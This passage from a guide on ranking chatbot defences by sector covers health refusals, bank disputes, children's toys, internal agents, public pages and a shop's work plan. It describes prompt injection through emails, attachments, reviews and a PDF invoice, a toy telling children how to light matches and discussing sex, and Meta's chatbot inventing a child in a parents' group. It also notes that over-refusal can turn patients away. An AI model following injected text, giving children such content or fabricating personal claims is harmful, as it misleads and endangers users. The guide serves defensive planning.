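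Refusing too many questions can also harm patients. Doctronic's other chief executive, Adam Oskowitz, points to about 125,000 preventable deaths a year in the US among people who don't take their medication as prescribed. A chatbot could help only some of them, because many can't afford the medication, but whoever runs a health page should still count the patients its safeguards turn away.

### Banks

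A bank should start with anything that lets an attacker act in a customer's account, such as the script that Positive Security hid in a PDF invoice.

Missed disputes come next. *Chatbots in consumer finance*, a 2023 report from the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, warns that a bank may break the law if its chatbot gives wrong information that the law requires to be accurate, or fails to recognise that a customer is using a legal right. The report creates no new obligations, but the laws it refers to already apply to chatbots.

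One customer complained to the bureau after contacting a bank's chat service three times about the same dispute. The service had promised to open a case and credit the account within 48 hours, but a week later there was no case. The complaint refers to "agents", so some may have been people. Either way, a promise in a chat is useless if nothing happens in the bank's own system. The bank should create the case with ordinary code and show the customer its number.

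The bank's application should send possible disputes to staff even when the model is unsure. If each extra conversation costs £3, 100 false alarms cost £300, which may be less than one unauthorised payment that the bank fails to investigate.

The CFPB also advises treating chat logs as sensitive, because customers type personal and account details in chats. It cites a 2018 attack on Inbenta, which supplied a chatbot for Ticketmaster UK's payments page. Hackers added code that recorded what customers entered. The attack affected 9.4 million people and exposed the details of 60,000 payment cards. It didn't involve tricking a language model, so a better model would not have prevented it. Banks can reduce this risk by keeping other companies' chat software off pages where customers enter card details.

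### Children's services

In applications for children, harmful answers are the first threat to deal with because a child may be less able than an adult to recognise them. OPB's *consumer and child advocacy groups warn against AI toys* (2025) describes Kumma, a teddy bear that told researchers how to find and light matches and talked in depth about sex. OpenAI suspended Kumma's maker, FoloToy, for violating OpenAI's policies. An operator can therefore lose access to its model as well as damage its reputation, and should plan how to run without that model.

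Stored conversations are the next concern. Bondu, another AI toy company, left more than 50,000 children's chat logs on a web portal that anyone with a Gmail account could open, without any prompt injection, according to the OECD's *AI Toy Company Exposes 50,000 Children's Chat Logs Due to Security Flaw* (2026). Logs for a children's service are safest when they are short and soon deleted, although the operator may have to keep some records of serious incidents.

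Two new US laws give further reasons to act. New York's governor signed one in October 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The bill, New York State Senate's *An act to amend the general business law* (2026), lists 12 "unsafe" features, including claims to be human, personal opinions, flattery and sexual content. An operator must establish that a user is not a minor before offering any of them. The attorney general can seek up to $25,000 for each violation.

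Although the law focuses on AI companions, it covers most chatbots that give adaptive answers in ordinary language. It exempts customer-service chatbots only if they are "unable to respond on topics outside of the specified purpose". Off-topic use is therefore a legal question even for the furniture shop, if New Yorkers use its page. If the shop's assistant writes a poem, it may lose the exemption, and if it then says it likes the customer's sofa, that may count as a personal opinion.

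Nobody yet knows how strictly courts will read "unable". On a strict reading, a system prompt is not enough, because even Gemini 2.5 Pro, among the strictest models that Lei and colleagues tested, answered about one in 120 disguised off-topic questions. Fixed replies would meet the condition much more clearly. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum says in Associated Press' *New York Enacts Ban on 'Unsafe' Chatbot Behavior With Kids* (2026) that several categories in the law are broad or undefined, so it isn't clear where ordinary conversation ends and prohibited behaviour begins.

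The law may also affect health pages. Legal 500's *New York Enacts AI Chatbot Safeguards For Minors* (2026) advises health companies to check whether the law covers their chatbots. One restricted feature is using health information the user shared more than 12 hours earlier, which a medical assistant might do routinely.

California's law is narrower but more detailed. Mondaq's *Adam's Law* explains that the law covers companion chatbots, which can sustain a relationship over several conversations, and exempts customer-service bots. Operators must either determine every user's age or give everyone the protections for children. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) sets default limits of one hour per session and two hours a day, which only a parent can change. Most of these duties begin on 1 July 2027.

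Whether an operator checks ages or treats every user as a child also affects the other threats. An operator that checks ages has more personal data to protect. Treating everyone as a child lets the operator collect less data, but adults then get the restricted service too. For a service aimed mainly at children, treating everyone as a child is usually simpler.

### Internal staff tools

Staff have less reason than strangers to waste tokens or publish an embarrassing answer, and both state laws exempt tools that a business provides only to its own staff. But an internal assistant can often access far more than one on a public page, and outsiders can still get text into it.

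*Agent-Sentry* (2026), a study of how to restrict agents, illustrates this with an email assistant. The study classes the tools that fetch contacts and drafts as trusted, because the email system manages that data. It classes the tools that read emails and attachments as untrusted, because anyone can send a message. A stranger can therefore put an instruction in front of the model without a password. Willison's list of cases includes Microsoft 365 Copilot and the workplace chat service Slack.

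An assistant that uses a staff member's login still needs limits on what it can do. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) points out that a valid credential may let an agent into a system without establishing which actions it is allowed to take there. A manager's assistant may need to open the salary file, but an email from a supplier should never be able to make it send that file out. The company could require approval for any message to an outside address.

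Approval becomes impractical if the agent does hundreds of jobs an hour. For a programming agent that can change a company's live systems, Meta instead proposes filtering the text the agent reads by author, with staff reviewing anything the filter blocks by mistake. The agent then keeps its access and tools but no longer reads text written by strangers.

Records that reach the wrong colleague come next, because a company's document store may contain salaries, complaints and redundancy plans. Wrong answers are the next priority after that. A colleague who knows the subject may catch one, but new staff, who probably ask the most questions, are less likely to.

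### Pages that publish output to everyone

Unsafe display comes first when a page shows the model's output to every visitor, because a stored script can run in every reader's browser and encoding the output is quick. Willison's argument that a provoked rant is "not a crisis" doesn't apply if every visitor sees the rant.

False statements also do more harm when many people read the same output. Suppose one in 50 people who read a false product summary loses money. A summary read by 500 people then causes about ten losses, while a wrong answer in a private chat causes at most one.

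A published answer can also disrupt a community without anyone attacking the model. Stanley and Lettie describe how Meta's AI chatbot commented in a support group for parents and shared made-up details about its own child. It offered no explanation, which confused the group. In a private chat, the same answer would have confused only one person.

A person can check a few product summaries before they appear, but can't check replies to public comments if the model posts them immediately. The operator could limit the model to approved replies, or hold back any reply that names a person, a competitor or a safety risk.

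### The order of work for the shop

The best order of work also depends on how long each defence takes. For Version A, the shop might estimate the following, again with invented figures.

| Job | Hours | Monthly loss prevented | Prevented per hour of work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending limit and token caps | 1 | $350 | $350 |
| Corrected documents and approved replies | 20 | $600 | $30 |
| Output filter, complete logs and a link to staff | 40 | $500 | $12.50 |
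| Topic classifier | 20 | $8 | $0.40 |

Bad publicity has the highest expected loss in Version A, but the defences against it come third because they take longer and work less well. A sensible order for Version A is:

1. Set a spending limit with the provider, then cap the tokens and requests on the server.
2. Make sure the page really is Version A. Remove any passwords from the system prompt and any reviews or private files from the document store, and encode the output in both the chat window and the staff's log viewer.
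3. Correct the documents about returns, refunds, guarantees and product safety, and write approved replies for the most consequential questions.
4. Filter offensive answers, keep complete logs and give customers an easy way to reach a person.
5. Leave off-topic use alone, unless the sample of logs shows a lot of it or the shop needs New York's exemption.

For Version B, the quickest defence against injection is to turn off the refund and order tools, which takes minutes. The shop can run the page as Version A while its developer builds the protections that the tools need:

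1. Turn off the refund and order tools, stop adding reviews to the prompt, and complete the first two jobs for Version A.
2. Write code that takes the customer's identity from the login, returns only that customer's orders, and checks every refund against the order, the amount and the returns policy.
3. Separate the model call that reads reviews from the one that handles orders, and block images from addresses the model wrote.
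4. Limit the number of model calls that one question can trigger.
5. Turn on the order lookup, then the refund tool, with staff approving each refund at first.
6. Continue with the documents, approved replies and output filter, as for Version A.
7. Consider an injection detector as an extra layer.

Staff can stop approving small refunds once the logs show that the code rejects the ones it should. Large refunds are rarer and mistakes in them cost more, so it makes sense for staff to keep approving those for longer.
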